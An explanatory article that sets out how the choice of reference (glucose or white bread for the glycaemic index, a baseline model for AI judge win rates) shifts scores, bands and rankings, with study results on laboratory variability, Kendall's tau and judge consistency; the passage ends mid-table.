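Conversion factors for individual people vary much more. Patient Care, a medical news site, reported on a study in which white bread had an average GI of 71, almost exactly the published value, but individual scores ranged from 44 to 132. A food that scored 80 against bread would convert to 35 using the lowest of those scores and 106 using the highest. Much of that range is probably noise, since responses varied more within individuals (about 43 percent) than between them (about 17 percent).

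### Order is steadier than values

The order of the rices stayed largely the same whichever reference Venn and colleagues used. This is partly because a new reference multiplies all of one person's scores by the same number, which can't change the order of the foods for that person. Comparing the European and Chinese groups is more informative, because the calculation doesn't guarantee that their orders will match. Jasmine came first and brown rice second in both groups, and Doongara came last or tied for last. Basmati and parboiled tied among the Europeans, while parboiled scored 5 points higher than basmati among the Chinese.

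The bands were much less stable. With glucose as the reference, jasmine, brown and parboiled rice were medium GI in the European group and high in the Chinese group, while Doongara rice was low in the European group and medium in the Chinese group. Only basmati stayed in the same band. Cornflakes were medium among the younger volunteers and high among the older ones. The low and high bands are only 15 points apart, so a difference of 10 to 17 points between groups can easily change a food's band. Venn and colleagues note that the reference would matter little if people used the index only to rank foods, but food labels now carry the numbers and bands.

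Foods also rank similarly in people with and without diabetes. In the 2008 tables, Atkinson and colleagues compared the scores of 20 common foods in the two groups and found a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Their fitted line raises low scores more than high ones. It predicts that a food with a GI of 30 in healthy people scores about 37 in people with diabetes, and that a food with a GI of 80 scores about 82.

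The ranking of foods may be less consistent between groups of people when the foods differ more. When Venn and colleagues used glucose as the reference, sucrose scored higher than three of the five rices in their European group but lower than all five in their Chinese group. Changing the reference would not remove this reversal, because it rescales the scores for sugar and rice together. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the agreement about rice.

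### What later research found

Venn and colleagues warned that they had tested only five kinds of rice and two cereals, in a few groups of people. The effect of the reference might differ for other ethnic groups or ages. They also did not know whether the conversion from one starchy reference to another, such as rice to white bread, would be the same for everyone.

Wolever, Giddens and Sievenpiper gave the main reply in *Effect of ethnicity on glycaemic index* (2015). Canada's health department, Health Canada, had opposed GI labels partly because a food's score might depend on the ethnicity of the volunteers. The researchers pooled eight studies with 28 comparisons between white and non-white volunteers, mostly using glucose or white bread as the reference. Scores averaged 3.3 points higher among the non-white volunteers, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference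 was 9.5 points for rice, which was clearly significant, but only 1.0 for the other 20 foods, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that ethnicity does not affect GI, "with the possible exception of rice".

This is not an independent retest of the rice result, because five of the eight rice comparisons come from the same New Zealand volunteers. Without those five, the average difference across all foods falls to 0.8 points. The other three, from an Australian study with only six people in each group, showed the opposite, with rice scoring about 21 points higher among white volunteers. Wolever and colleagues found that the ethnic difference was concentrated in studies they rated as lower quality, including the one with the five rices. They caution that they devised the rating system themselves and that nobody had validated it. Their analysis did not cover age, so it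 doesn't settle the question about cornflakes.

The order of foods again changed less than their scores did. Across all 28 comparisons, the correlation between food scores measured in white and non-white volunteers was 0.82. For the five rices in the New Zealand experiment it was 0.95, even though the two groups' scores differed by an average of 12 points.

Wolever and colleagues suggest that chewing might explain the rice result. The Chinese volunteers had chewed all five kinds of rice into smaller pieces than the Europeans had, and the difference was significant for three of them. Smaller pieces digest faster. Using another rice as the reference might cancel out a difference in chewing, but a glucose drink can't because it isn't chewed. The suggestion is speculative because the researchers had no data linking each person's chewing to their scores.

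Milk is a clearer example of a difference that the usual references can't remove. Wolever and colleagues compared two older studies in which nine foods had nearly the same average GI among African and white volunteers, 53.6 and 54.4. But milk scored 3 among the Africans and 34 among the white volunteers, presumably because the Africans had less lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Using bread instead of glucose would not remove this difference, because digesting ordinary bread doesn't depend on lactase either.

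## Do AI rankings change when the reference model changes?

AI rankings can change with the reference model when the score is a win rate. Suppose that half of a benchmark's prompts ask for code and half for prose, and that the judge always prefers the better answer. Model A specializes in code, while model B is equally good at both.

| | Quality of code | Quality of prose |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 4 |
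| Model B | 6 | 6 |
| First reference | 7 | 3 |
| Second reference | 5 | 5 |

A beats the first reference on every prompt and B beats it only on prose, so A's win rate is 100 percent and B's is 50 percent. Against the second reference, A wins only on code and B wins on every prompt, so the win rates are reversed. Neither model has changed, and the judge has made no mistakes. The two models would tie in a direct comparison.

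The first reference favors A because it is hard to beat at code and easy to beat at prose. The second favors B because it is mediocre at both. A win rate ignores margins, so A gets no more credit for beating the second reference at code by 4 points than B gets for beating it by 1.

Changing the reference can't reorder systems when every system's result is divided by the reference's result. AILuminate scores violation rates this way, though a new reference can still move systems into other grades. If the new reference had a violation rate of 1 percent instead of 2, a system with a rate of 0.8 percent would go from a relative score of 0.4 to 0.8, and its grade would drop from Very Good to Good.

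Reversals like the one between A and B also happen in practice. WildBench, a benchmark with 1,024 prompts, compares every model with three references. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) lists the results for 21 models, four of which appear below. A positive score means the judge preferred the model's answers over the reference's on balance.

| Model | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B |
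|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.3 (2nd) | 39.1 (3rd) | 48.0 (4th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.4 (4th) | 40.9 (2nd) | 50.2 (3rd) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −11.3 (5th) | 27.2 (7th) | 40.1 (8th) |
| Llama 3 70B | −18.4 (7th) | 30.1 (5th) | 45.8 (5th) |

Chance could shift each of these scores by a few points, so Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be level. The other two models moved further, with Gemini 1.5 Flash 7 points ahead of Llama 3 70B when the reference is GPT-4 Turbo and 6 points behind when it is Llama 2. These are some of the clearest changes in the list, though. GPT-4o came first and Gemma 2B came last against all three references.

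### Trying 22 models as the reference

In the largest test of this problem, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared every pair of 22 models on the same 750 prompts, and also ranked the models using each one in turn as the reference. Five AI models judged the answers: DeepSeek-V3, two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. They made about 866,000 comparisons in total, so the researchers could check the ranking from each reference model against the ranking from all the pairs.

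They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the rankings disagree on the order of 5 of the 231 pairs, tau is (226 − 5) ÷ 231, or 0.957.

That was the best result with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small Google model. The worst was 0.818, with OpenAI's o3 as the reference. The table shows a few of the 22 references, with tau converted into reversed pairs.

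| Reference | Agreement with all-pairs ranking (tau) | Reversed pairs, out of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.922 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 |

The average tau over all 22 references was 0.901, or about 11 reversed pairs. o3 ranked last as a reference even though it was the strongest model in the set. This is a problem because evaluators often choose the strongest model they know of as the reference. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues plotted each reference's tau against its own position in the all-pairs ranking, they got an inverted U, with models in the middle making the best references and models near the top and bottom making the worst.

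The evidence is stronger for the top of the ranking than for the bottom. o3 was the worst reference with all five judges, and with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, its tau fell to 0.662, which means 39 pairs were reversed. Llama 4 Maverick was a poor reference with three judges but a good one with the two GPT-OSS judges, with tau values of 0.922 and 0.905. Those two judges may have ranked it higher, since the order of the models changed between judges.

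Rank correlations varied more in a smaller run on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. With Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B as the reference, the correlation was 0.964, which is one reversed pair out of 55. Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, gave the lowest correlation at 0.600, or 11 reversed pairs. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo was second worst at 0.782.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already noticed part of this pattern in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They tried 18 models as the reference and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which come from human votes. For most of the strong judges, agreement fell as the reference got stronger. They found a downward slope rather than an inverted U, perhaps because they had picked models that ranked highly on Chatbot Arena and none was weak enough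 to show the other side of the curve.

### Why the strongest model makes a poor reference

o3 beat all 21 rivals on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts. On those prompts every rival gets the same result, a loss, so two-thirds of the comparisons contribute nothing to a ranking by win rate. This is saturation, and a very weak reference causes it too, because nearly everyone wins.

The 21 rivals form 210 pairs, and a prompt separates a pair only when one rival beats the reference and the other loses to it. If 10 rivals win and 11 lose, the prompt separates 10 × 11 = 110 pairs, or 52 percent. If only one wins, it separates 20 pairs, or 10 percent, and if none wins, it separates none. So even an ideally placed reference leaves about half of the pairs undecided on any one prompt, which a direct comparison would not.

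Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a comparison between two models informative if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference on the same prompt. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average share of informative comparisons across all pairs and prompts was lowest with o3 as the reference (45.5 percent) and highest with o3 Mini (61.1 percent).

These shares exceed what simple wins and losses would allow because the judge chose from five verdicts. The verdicts separate a slight loss from a clear one, while a win rate counts both as losses. If o3 beats everyone on 500 prompts, the other 250 can supply at most 33 percentage points of its 45.5. The rest must come from differences in how badly the rivals lost.

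Glucose has a similar position among foods, since most raise blood glucose less than it does. It still works as a reference because laboratories measure the size of the difference.

Across the 22 references, the share of comparisons that were informative accounts for about 59 percent of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking. Some large differences remain unexplained. Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B had nearly the same share, 57.6 and 57.8 percent, but using Qwen as the reference reversed 18 pairs, compared with 5 for Gemma.

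The example of A and B suggests one reason. Both references separate A from B on exactly half of the prompts, so they are equally informative, yet they produce opposite rankings. The informative share measures how much evidence a reference provides about two models, but not whether the reference's own strengths and weaknesses favor one of them.

### Does the reference matter as much as the judge?

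Evaluators usually choose the judge more carefully than the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the two choices by measuring how well the resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025.

The researchers first changed the judge while keeping the full tournament. Agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.333 for Qwen3 8B, the smallest judge, to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B, a difference of 0.18. Changing the reference while keeping the judge made a difference of 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. The researchers conclude that the reference matters about as much as the judge, or more.

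The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the summary that compares judges doesn't match the full lists. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the summary gives 0.562 for the best reference and 0.371 for the worst, a gap of 0.19. The full list gives 0.581 for the best (Qwen3 32B) and 0.324 for the worst (o3), a gap of 0.26. The lists for the other judges also differ from the summary, but the overall range of gaps is much the same, 0.16 to 0.30.

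A bigger problem is that the comparison sets the best and worst of 22 references against the best and worst of only five judges, and the gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of candidates. Standard deviations, which are a fairer measure, are 0.04 to 0.07 across the references, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across the five judges. On this measure, the choice of reference and the choice of judge matter about equally, or the judge matters slightly more. The reference still matters too much to pick out of habit.

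With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, six of the 22 single references produced rankings that agreed with the human ranking better than the full tournament of all pairs, whose agreement was 0.495. A full tournament reflects the judge's preferences more accurately, including those that people don't share, so extra comparisons by the same judge can't correct them.

The choice of reference model also affects rankings when humans, rather than AI models, are the judges. *The Progress Illusion* describes a test on 55,000 human votes released by Chatbot Arena, covering 64 models. The researchers kept only the votes that involved one chosen model, ranked the others by their win rates against it, and compared this ranking with the official one. They repeated this for the ten models with the most votes. Agreement was highest, at 0.583, with Claude Instant 1 as the reference and lowest, at 0.399, with GPT-4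 Turbo, the reference model that AlpacaEval uses.

All ten results are low, partly because there were few votes per opponent. A reference with 3,448 votes and up to 63 opponents has about 55 votes per opponent, and different opponents faced different prompts. But a shortage of votes doesn't explain GPT-4 Turbo's last place well, because it had 7,387 votes, more than any of the other nine. It was also a very strong model for its time. *The Progress Illusion* reports that it was the best of the ten references at ranking the top quarter of models and did worse on the other quarters, as one would expect if it beat the weaker models nearly every time.

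### Judges that contradict themselves

The judge in the A and B example was perfectly consistent, but real judges sometimes contradict themselves, which is a second reason rankings can depend on the reference. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A looks better than B when the two are compared directly. B looks better when C is the reference, because B beats C and A loses to C.

Xu and colleagues looked for such contradictions on AlpacaEval by showing a judge three models' answers to the same prompt, two at a time. The judge made each comparison twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four results. They treated an average preference between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie. Their definition of non-transitivity also included cases where A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C.

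With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, verdicts were non-transitive on 4 percent of prompts when the three models were far apart in ability and on 8.5 percent when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21 to 23 percent regardless of the gap between the models.

Most of these violations involve near-ties. When the researchers stopped treating close results as ties, so that almost only full cycles counted as violations, the rate was below 3 percent for both judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell more because it chose answers mainly by their position. Its average preference over both answer orders was therefore close to 50 percent, which the first method recorded as a tie.

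The order of the answers also explains most of GPT-4 Turbo's violations. For the three closely matched models, its preferences were the same in both orders on 217 of the 805 prompts, and only one of those prompts produced a violation. The other 588 prompts produced 67. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing raised the number of prompts with stable preferences to 301, but it also more than doubled the number of violations, from 68 to 153. Giving the judge a checklist of what a good answer should contain reduced violations slightly, from 68 to 64.

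Research from 2026 found similar rates in newer judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, the share of violations was 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. The high figure for Gemini 2.5 shows that newer judges aren't automatically more consistent. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that such violations are common, vary with the model and the task, and are worse in weaker judges.

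Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, applied a stricter test to four judges. Four AI models summarized 200 science articles from the *Guardian* at nearly equal length, and each judge picked the better summary in every pair, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers checked for cycles only in sets of three summaries where the judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. Across the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, at most 1.7 percent of these sets contained a cycle, and four combinations had none.

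However, few sets of three passed that filter. In the worst combinations, only 117 to 161 of 800 passed, because the judges changed their verdict on 24 to 53 percent of pairs when the order was swapped. This was a hard test because the summaries were close paraphrases of each other. The results suggest that a judge with a real preference rarely prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that many of the other verdicts depend on the order in which the summaries are shown.

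### Rankings can shift without any cycles

Contradictions on single prompts mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole benchmark. They compared all pairs among 20 models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and found no three models where the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Such a cycle did appear when they kept only one randomly chosen result per prompt instead of averaging over both answer orders. Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5 72B.

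A judge can rank models consistently on each kind of prompt and still produce a cycle overall. Suppose a benchmark has three equally common kinds of prompt. The judge ranks the models A, B, C on the first kind, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two-thirds of prompts, B beats C on two-thirds, and C beats A on two-thirds. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that AI models whose choices look incoherent may be switching between several consistent orderings in this way. Social choice theorists have long known of the same problem in elections.

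Even without cycles, the rankings by Xu and colleagues depended on the reference. The researchers ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the reference once, and only 20 percent of the models held the same place in every ranking. On average, 61 percent of the models held the same place in any two rankings.

The A and B example shows how this is possible. It also has no cycle, because A beats the first reference, B beats the second, and every other pairing is a tie. Having no cycles guarantees only that models can be put in an order consistent with who wins each direct comparison. A leaderboard with a single reference instead ranks models by their win rates against it, so two models that both beat the reference can easily change places when a different reference is harder for one of them.

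Keeping exactly the same place is also a demanding standard. If the tenth model in a ranking of 20 moves up to fifth, the models from fifth to ninth each drop a place, even though their order relative to each other hasn't changed. Only five of the 190 pairs that Kendall's tau compares would be reversed.

### Is the ranking still good enough?

Despite their results, Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't reject the use of a single reference model. They accept that judges give contradictory verdicts on individual prompts, but argue that averaging hundreds of verdicts removes much of the noise and gives a practical approximation of the models' relative quality.

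The correlations give this view a good deal of support. An average tau of 0.901 means that a typical single reference puts about 95 percent of pairs in the same order as the full tournament does. Even with o3 as the reference, the figure is 91 percent when DeepSeek-V3 is the judge, though only 83 percent when GPT-OSS 120B is. A single reference is usually enough to tell whether a model belongs near the top or the bottom.

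Other experiments also found that, with strong judges, rankings based on a single reference model agreed only slightly less with human rankings. Gao and colleagues ranked their 18 models on Arena-Hard's prompts, first by comparing every pair of models and then by comparing each model only with an early version of GPT-4. They compared both results with the human ranking.

| Judge | All pairs (tau) | One reference (tau) |
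|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.843 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.817 | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.582 |

The full tournament needs nine times as many comparisons, which is a lot for a gain of 0.004 or 0.04. The loss from using a reference model instead was larger for the two judges lower in the table.

The choice of reference also mattered less in the AlpacaEval experiment in *The Progress Illusion* than in the work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Across 20 references, agreement with the human ranking of 46 models ranged from 0.673 to 0.795. Agreement varied even less across the three WildBench references, from 0.852 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B to 0.890 for Claude 3 Haiku, which falls between them in strength. Both sets of ranked models included very weak and very strong ones, which are easy to order correctly with almost any reference.

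Averaging over more prompts removes only errors that point in different directions on different prompts. If half the prompts asked for code, Model A would score 100 percent against the first reference and 50 percent against the second, whether there were a thousand prompts or a million. Saturation can also persist as prompts are added. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that with about 600 prompts, the average single-reference ranking agreed with people as well as the full tournament did. The ranking against o3 was still far behind at 750.

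The high correlations also come mostly from pairs of models that are far apart, but developers often need to compare two versions of the same model. *The Progress Illusion* reports that AlpacaEval's length-corrected ranking has a tau of 0.869 with the human ranking overall, but only 0.196 for models less than 2 points apart, which is about the size of improvement that recent papers report. Random ordering would give a tau of 0. With the 20 alternative references, tau for these close pairs averaged between −0.01 and 0.14, depending on how strong the references were.

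People may also be unable to order such similar models reliably, so Gao and colleagues left out every pair whose human ratings had overlapping confidence intervals. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau still fell by about 0.25 when they counted only models within roughly 40 rating points of each other, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 56 percent. Agreement fell sharply for nearly every method they tried, including full tournaments, so a better reference model would solve only part of the problem.

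## Do laboratories that use the same reference agree on a food?

Laboratories that test the same food against glucose agree only roughly. Their scores typically have a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points. Laboratories can still tell low-GI foods from high-GI ones with that much variation, but it can move many foods into a neighboring band. Scores vary far more between individual volunteers than between laboratories, and researchers still disagree about whether that makes the index a poor guide to what one person should eat.

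### From seven centers to 28 laboratories

Wolever, Vorster and colleagues (2003), in *Determination of the glycaemic index of foods*, supplied instant potato, rice, spaghetti and barley to nutrition departments in seven centers. Each center fed 8 to 12 healthy people these foods and locally bought white bread, and the researchers did all the calculations in one place. The centers' average scores for a food had a standard deviation of 10.6 points. In the two centers that took blood from a vein instead of a fingertip, the same person's results varied twice as much from day to day. Without those two centers, the standard deviation fell to 9.0.

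The differences between centers were not statistically significant, but with about ten people in each center, only large differences would have reached significance. The rice would have counted as low GI in one center, medium in three and high in the other three.

By 2008 many laboratories offered GI tests as a service, so Wolever, Brand-Miller and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial, reported in *Measuring the glycemic index of foods*. They sent cheese puffs and fruit leather, a chewy sheet of dried fruit, to 28 laboratories, which tested 311 people. Cheese puffs averaged a GI of 74.3, with a standard deviation of 10.5 between laboratories, and fruit leather averaged 33.2, with a standard deviation of 7.2.

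If the results followed a bell curve, about a third of the 28 laboratories would score cheese puffs below 70, the threshold for high GI, and roughly one would classify them as low GI. Almost none would place fruit leather outside the low range. The two foods are 41 points apart, so if one laboratory tested cheese puffs and another tested fruit leather, their results would almost never put the foods in the wrong order.

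### Different scores from the same blood readings

Some of the disagreement between laboratories in the 2008 trial came from their arithmetic. The laboratories calculated their own scores and sent their raw readings to the organizers, who recalculated everything. At 54 percent of the laboratories, the areas under the curve differed from the organizers' calculations. Partly for this reason, 19 percent of the reported GIs were off by more than 5 points.

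Laboratories using the trapezoidal rule can calculate different areas from the same readings when blood glucose dips below the fasting level. In the earlier example, glucose went from 0.6 above that level to 0.3 below it in 30 minutes, and the correct area was 6. A laboratory that replaced the negative reading with zero would get 9, and one that subtracted the area below the fasting level would get 4.5. Averaging errors can also change the GI. In the earlier two-person example, pooling the areas before dividing, instead of averaging the individual scores, gave a GI of 57.5 instead of 65.

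Wolever and colleagues found no relationship between the volunteers' scores and their age, sex, ethnicity or body mass index. The laboratories differed in how much each volunteer's responses to repeated glucose tests varied, and in their rules about drinking alcohol before a test. Together, these two differences accounted for about half of the variation in the laboratories' average scores.

Volunteers whose responses to glucose varied more tended to get lower scores. One unusually large response could cause this, because it raises both the variation and the average in the denominator. In the earlier example of glucose tests with areas of 160, 200 and 240, changing the third area to 360 would raise the CV from 20 to 44 percent and lower the food's score from 75 to 62.5.

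The spread of individual scores within a laboratory was also related to how the laboratory measured glucose, whether it measured each blood sample twice, and what it let people eat for dinner the night before. These three factors and the variation in glucose responses explained 81 percent of the differences in spread.

### Six foods in three laboratories

ISO's 2010 standard includes rules based on lessons from both trials, such as a limit on how much responses to glucose may vary. In a 2019 study, Wolever and colleagues tested the standard by sending the same batches of six foods to three laboratories. The table shows each laboratory's average score.

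| Food | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 | Laboratory 3 | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gingerbread | 81 | 88 | 89 | High in all |
| Corn flakes | 77 | 77 | 66 | High, high, medium |
| White bread | 76 | 65 | 63 | High, medium, medium |
| Cracker | 51 | 61 | 60 | Low, medium, medium |
| Sandwich biscuit | 44 | 56 | 52 | Low, medium, low |
| Plain biscuit | 48 | 47 | 45 | Low in all |

Four of the six foods changed bands between laboratories, but no food was low in one and high in another. Laboratories 2 and 3 ranked all six foods identically, and Laboratory 1 differed only in placing the plain biscuit above the sandwich biscuit. The gaps between scores were less consistent. White bread scored 25 points higher than the cracker in Laboratory 1 and 3 points higher in Laboratory 3.

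The standard deviation between laboratories, averaged over the six foods, was 5.1 points, well below the 9 points of the earlier trials. The ISO rules may explain only a little of the difference. Wolever and colleagues point out that the same three laboratories had a standard deviation of 5.9 points in the earlier trial, so they were probably better than average to begin with.

A reader who finds two published values for one food needs to know how far apart they can be by chance. If each value has a standard deviation of 5.1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.1, or 7.2. About 95 percent of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the margin is

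1.96 × √2 × 5.1 ≈ 14 points in either direction.

Suppose one laboratory gives a biscuit a GI of 52 and another gives it 64. A shopper would take the first score to mean low GI and the second to mean medium GI, although repeat tests of a single food often differ by 12 points. A difference of 20 points would suggest that the recipe, preparation or test method differed.

The margin is just under the 15 points between the top of the low band and the bottom of the high band, so the test can distinguish low-GI foods from high-GI ones. Wolever and colleagues calculate that if a food averages 55 in a test on ten people, the chance that its true GI is 70 or more is 1.6 to 4.4 percent, depending on the laboratory. The test is less reliable at separating neighboring bands. If a food's true GI is on the border between low and medium, about half of all tests will put it in each band.

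Chance differences between the laboratories' volunteers could explain nearly all of the disagreement in 2019. Even with identical methods, the averages of laboratories with 13 to 15 volunteers each would differ by about 5 points, given how much individual scores varied, and the observed figure was 5.1. By the same reasoning, the margin of ±14 is too narrow for smaller tests. It would be about ±17 for two laboratories that each used ten volunteers, the ISO minimum.

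### White bread in 63 people

Nirupa Matthan and colleagues at Tufts University tested one food, white bread, in many more people. According to *High variability suggests glycemic index is unreliable indicator of blood sugar response* (2016), 63 healthy adults each ate the bread on three mornings and drank glucose on three others over 12 weeks. The bread's average GI was 62, which is medium, with a standard deviation of 15 between people.

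| Band | People | Range of their average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 35 to 55 |
| Medium | 23 | 57 to 67 |
| High | 18 | 70 to 103 |

One person's score could also change by more than 60 points from one trial to the next.

Two of the same researchers had helped run a smaller experiment nine years earlier, the one in which individual scores for white bread ranged from 44 to 132. Vega-López, Ausman and colleagues (2007), in *Interindividual Variability and Intra-Individual Reproducibility of Glycemic Index Values*, had 14 people complete three rounds of testing with the same commercial bread. The group's average score was 78 in the first round, 60 in the second and 75 in the third, so the bread's rating changed from high to medium and back to high. One woman scored 7, 77 and 60, while another scored 76, 67 and 70.

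The averages of 78 and 60 had standard errors of 10 and 5 points, so the drop between them could be chance. Although 14 people is more than ISO requires, their average was much less precise than those of the 2019 laboratories. The researchers drew blood from a vein, which was associated with twice the usual day-to-day variation in the 2003 trial. That probably made their results noisier than those of a modern finger-prick test.

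Matthan concluded that GI values are "unlikely to be useful in guiding food choices" and impractical for food labels or dietary guidelines aimed at individuals. She compared the variation within a person, about 20 percent, to an equally large error in a cholesterol test, which could make the difference between a normal result and a high risk of heart disease.

### Is the average precise enough?

Wolever and colleagues reply that the GI describes a food, and that volunteers are only a means of measuring it. Because a person's response varies so much from day to day, laboratories need at least ten people to get a reliable value, and nobody should expect one person's result to match the average. They add that the spread in Matthan's experiment was smaller than in 16 of the 18 combinations of food and laboratory in their own experiment, probably because each of Matthan's volunteers ate the bread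 three times instead of once. Wolever has a stake in this because he works for the company that ran the Canadian laboratory, and two of his coauthors worked for the food maker Mondelez.

In Matthan's study, going from 10 volunteers to 63 changed neither the average nor the standard deviation. Matthan's team took this to mean that larger samples didn't reduce the variability, but Wolever's team took it to mean that ten people are enough.

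Neither conclusion follows, because the standard deviation measures how much people differ, and testing more people doesn't make them more alike. A larger group does reduce the uncertainty about the average. With 63 people and a standard deviation of 15, the 95 percent confidence interval around 62 is about 58 to 66, which is within the medium band. With ten people, it would be about 51 to 73 and span all three bands. Matthan's data support the idea that white bread has a measurable average GI, but they also show that the minimum sample of ten is too small to assign it a band with confidence.

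That weakness matters most for labels. Jones (2018), in *Counterpoint*, argues that sorting foods into low, medium and high is prone to error because the standard deviations are as large as the width of the medium band. If she means the variation between people, that is the wrong figure for judging a group's average. The variation between laboratories is smaller, at 5 to 9 points, while the medium band is 14 points wide. Her conclusion still holds, because four of the six foods in 2019 changed bands.

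### Do people really differ, or is it noise?

Wolever's argument is strongest if everyone would get about the same score after enough repeat tests. In *Another approach to estimating the reliability of the glycaemic index* (2010), Williams, Venn and colleagues accept his premise that a useful GI must be the same for nearly everyone, but say their own experiment shows it isn't. Among their 20 volunteers, scores for white bread ranged from 46 to 138. One of these critics manages a GI consultancy, so the dispute doesn't simply divide people who sell GI tests from people who don't.

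A range like that mixes lasting differences between people with day-to-day noise, and Matthan's data can be used to separate the two roughly. Variation of 20 percent around an average of 62 is about 12 points per trial. Averaging three trials would reduce this to about 7 points, or to about 10 if each trial were divided by the average of the same three glucose tests, which have their own error. Both figures are well below the 15 points observed. Lasting differences between people account for the rest, with a standard deviation of roughly 11 to 13 points.

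The 2007 experiment suggests a similar size. Vega-López and colleagues found a variation of 17.8 percent between people, which is about 13 points on their average of 71. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 14 people, but its agreement with the later experiment makes it more credible.

A blood test also suggests that the differences are partly real. According to Tufts University, a person's HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over the preceding months, accounted for 16 percent of the variability in scores for white bread. Random noise on the test mornings would not correlate with HbA1c. The volunteers' insulin responses accounted for 15 percent, which is weaker evidence because insulin rises with blood glucose, so a chance fluctuation on one morning would affect both.

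This result is compatible with the 2008 trial, in which age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index had no detectable effect on individual scores. Matthan's team also found that sex and body mass index had little effect. Two people of the same age and weight can still differ in how well their bodies control glucose. Wolever and colleagues regret that their 2019 study had no insulin-resistant group for comparison.

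Studies using continuous glucose monitors, which are small wearable sensors, have produced conflicting results on how much one person's responses to the same meal vary. Hengist, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Imprecision nutrition?*, gave 30 people without diabetes the same meals about a week apart under controlled conditions, recorded 1,056 repeated responses, and concluded that individual responses were unreliable. *Perspective* (2022), a critique of the index, cites two studies of 800 and 1,002 people that found nearly the opposite. In both, responses to the same meal varied greatly between people but were very similar within each person.

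Part of the noise comes from the quantity the GI uses, the incremental area under the glucose curve. *Interpreting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Through Metabolic Physiology* (2026) reports that a person's average glucose level after a meal is fairly reproducible, while the incremental area may vary more from day to day. Subtracting the fasting level helps explain why. If glucose averages 6.0 mmol/L after a meal and the fasting level is 4.8, the rise is 1.2. A change of 0.3 in the average is 5 percent of the level but 25 percent of the rise.

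### Choosing between two foods

Matthan's experiment included only one food besides glucose, so it couldn't test whether the GI helps a person choose between foods. Someone who responds strongly to white bread may respond strongly to other starches too, as the Chinese volunteers did to all five kinds of rice. The person's scores would then be far from the published ones but could still put the foods in the right order.

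The experiment by Williams and colleagues did include several foods. They had judged the GI by a reliability coefficient:

reliability = (variance between people) ÷ (variance between people + variance within people).

The reliability coefficient for white bread was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wolever objected that this coefficient measures how well a test tells people apart, which a test of foods isn't supposed to do. He used the variance between foods instead and estimated a reliability of 0.97 for telling potatoes from chickpeas in the same volunteers. But this was an easy comparison, because potatoes had a GI of 87 and chickpeas 28. The GIs of potatoes and white bread were too close for the experiment to separate.

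In the 2019 measurements, the average area was 195 for gingerbread, 159 for white bread, 141 for the cracker and 111 for the plain biscuit. If a person responds like the average volunteer, but their area for a given food varies from day to day with a CV of 25 percent, gingerbread would cause a larger rise than the plain biscuit in about 93 percent of comparisons between one morning and another. White bread would cause a larger rise than the cracker in only about 63 percent.

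## Do evaluators that use the same reference model agree on an AI system?

Evaluators that share a reference model agree on a system if their judges differ only in how strict they are. Evaluators can disagree if a judge favors certain models or styles, or if they run the system with different software and settings. Suppose three judges read the same answers from a reference model and a system.

| | Reference's violation rate | System's violation rate | Relative score |
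|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Judge Y | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Judge Z | 4% | 4% | 1.0 |

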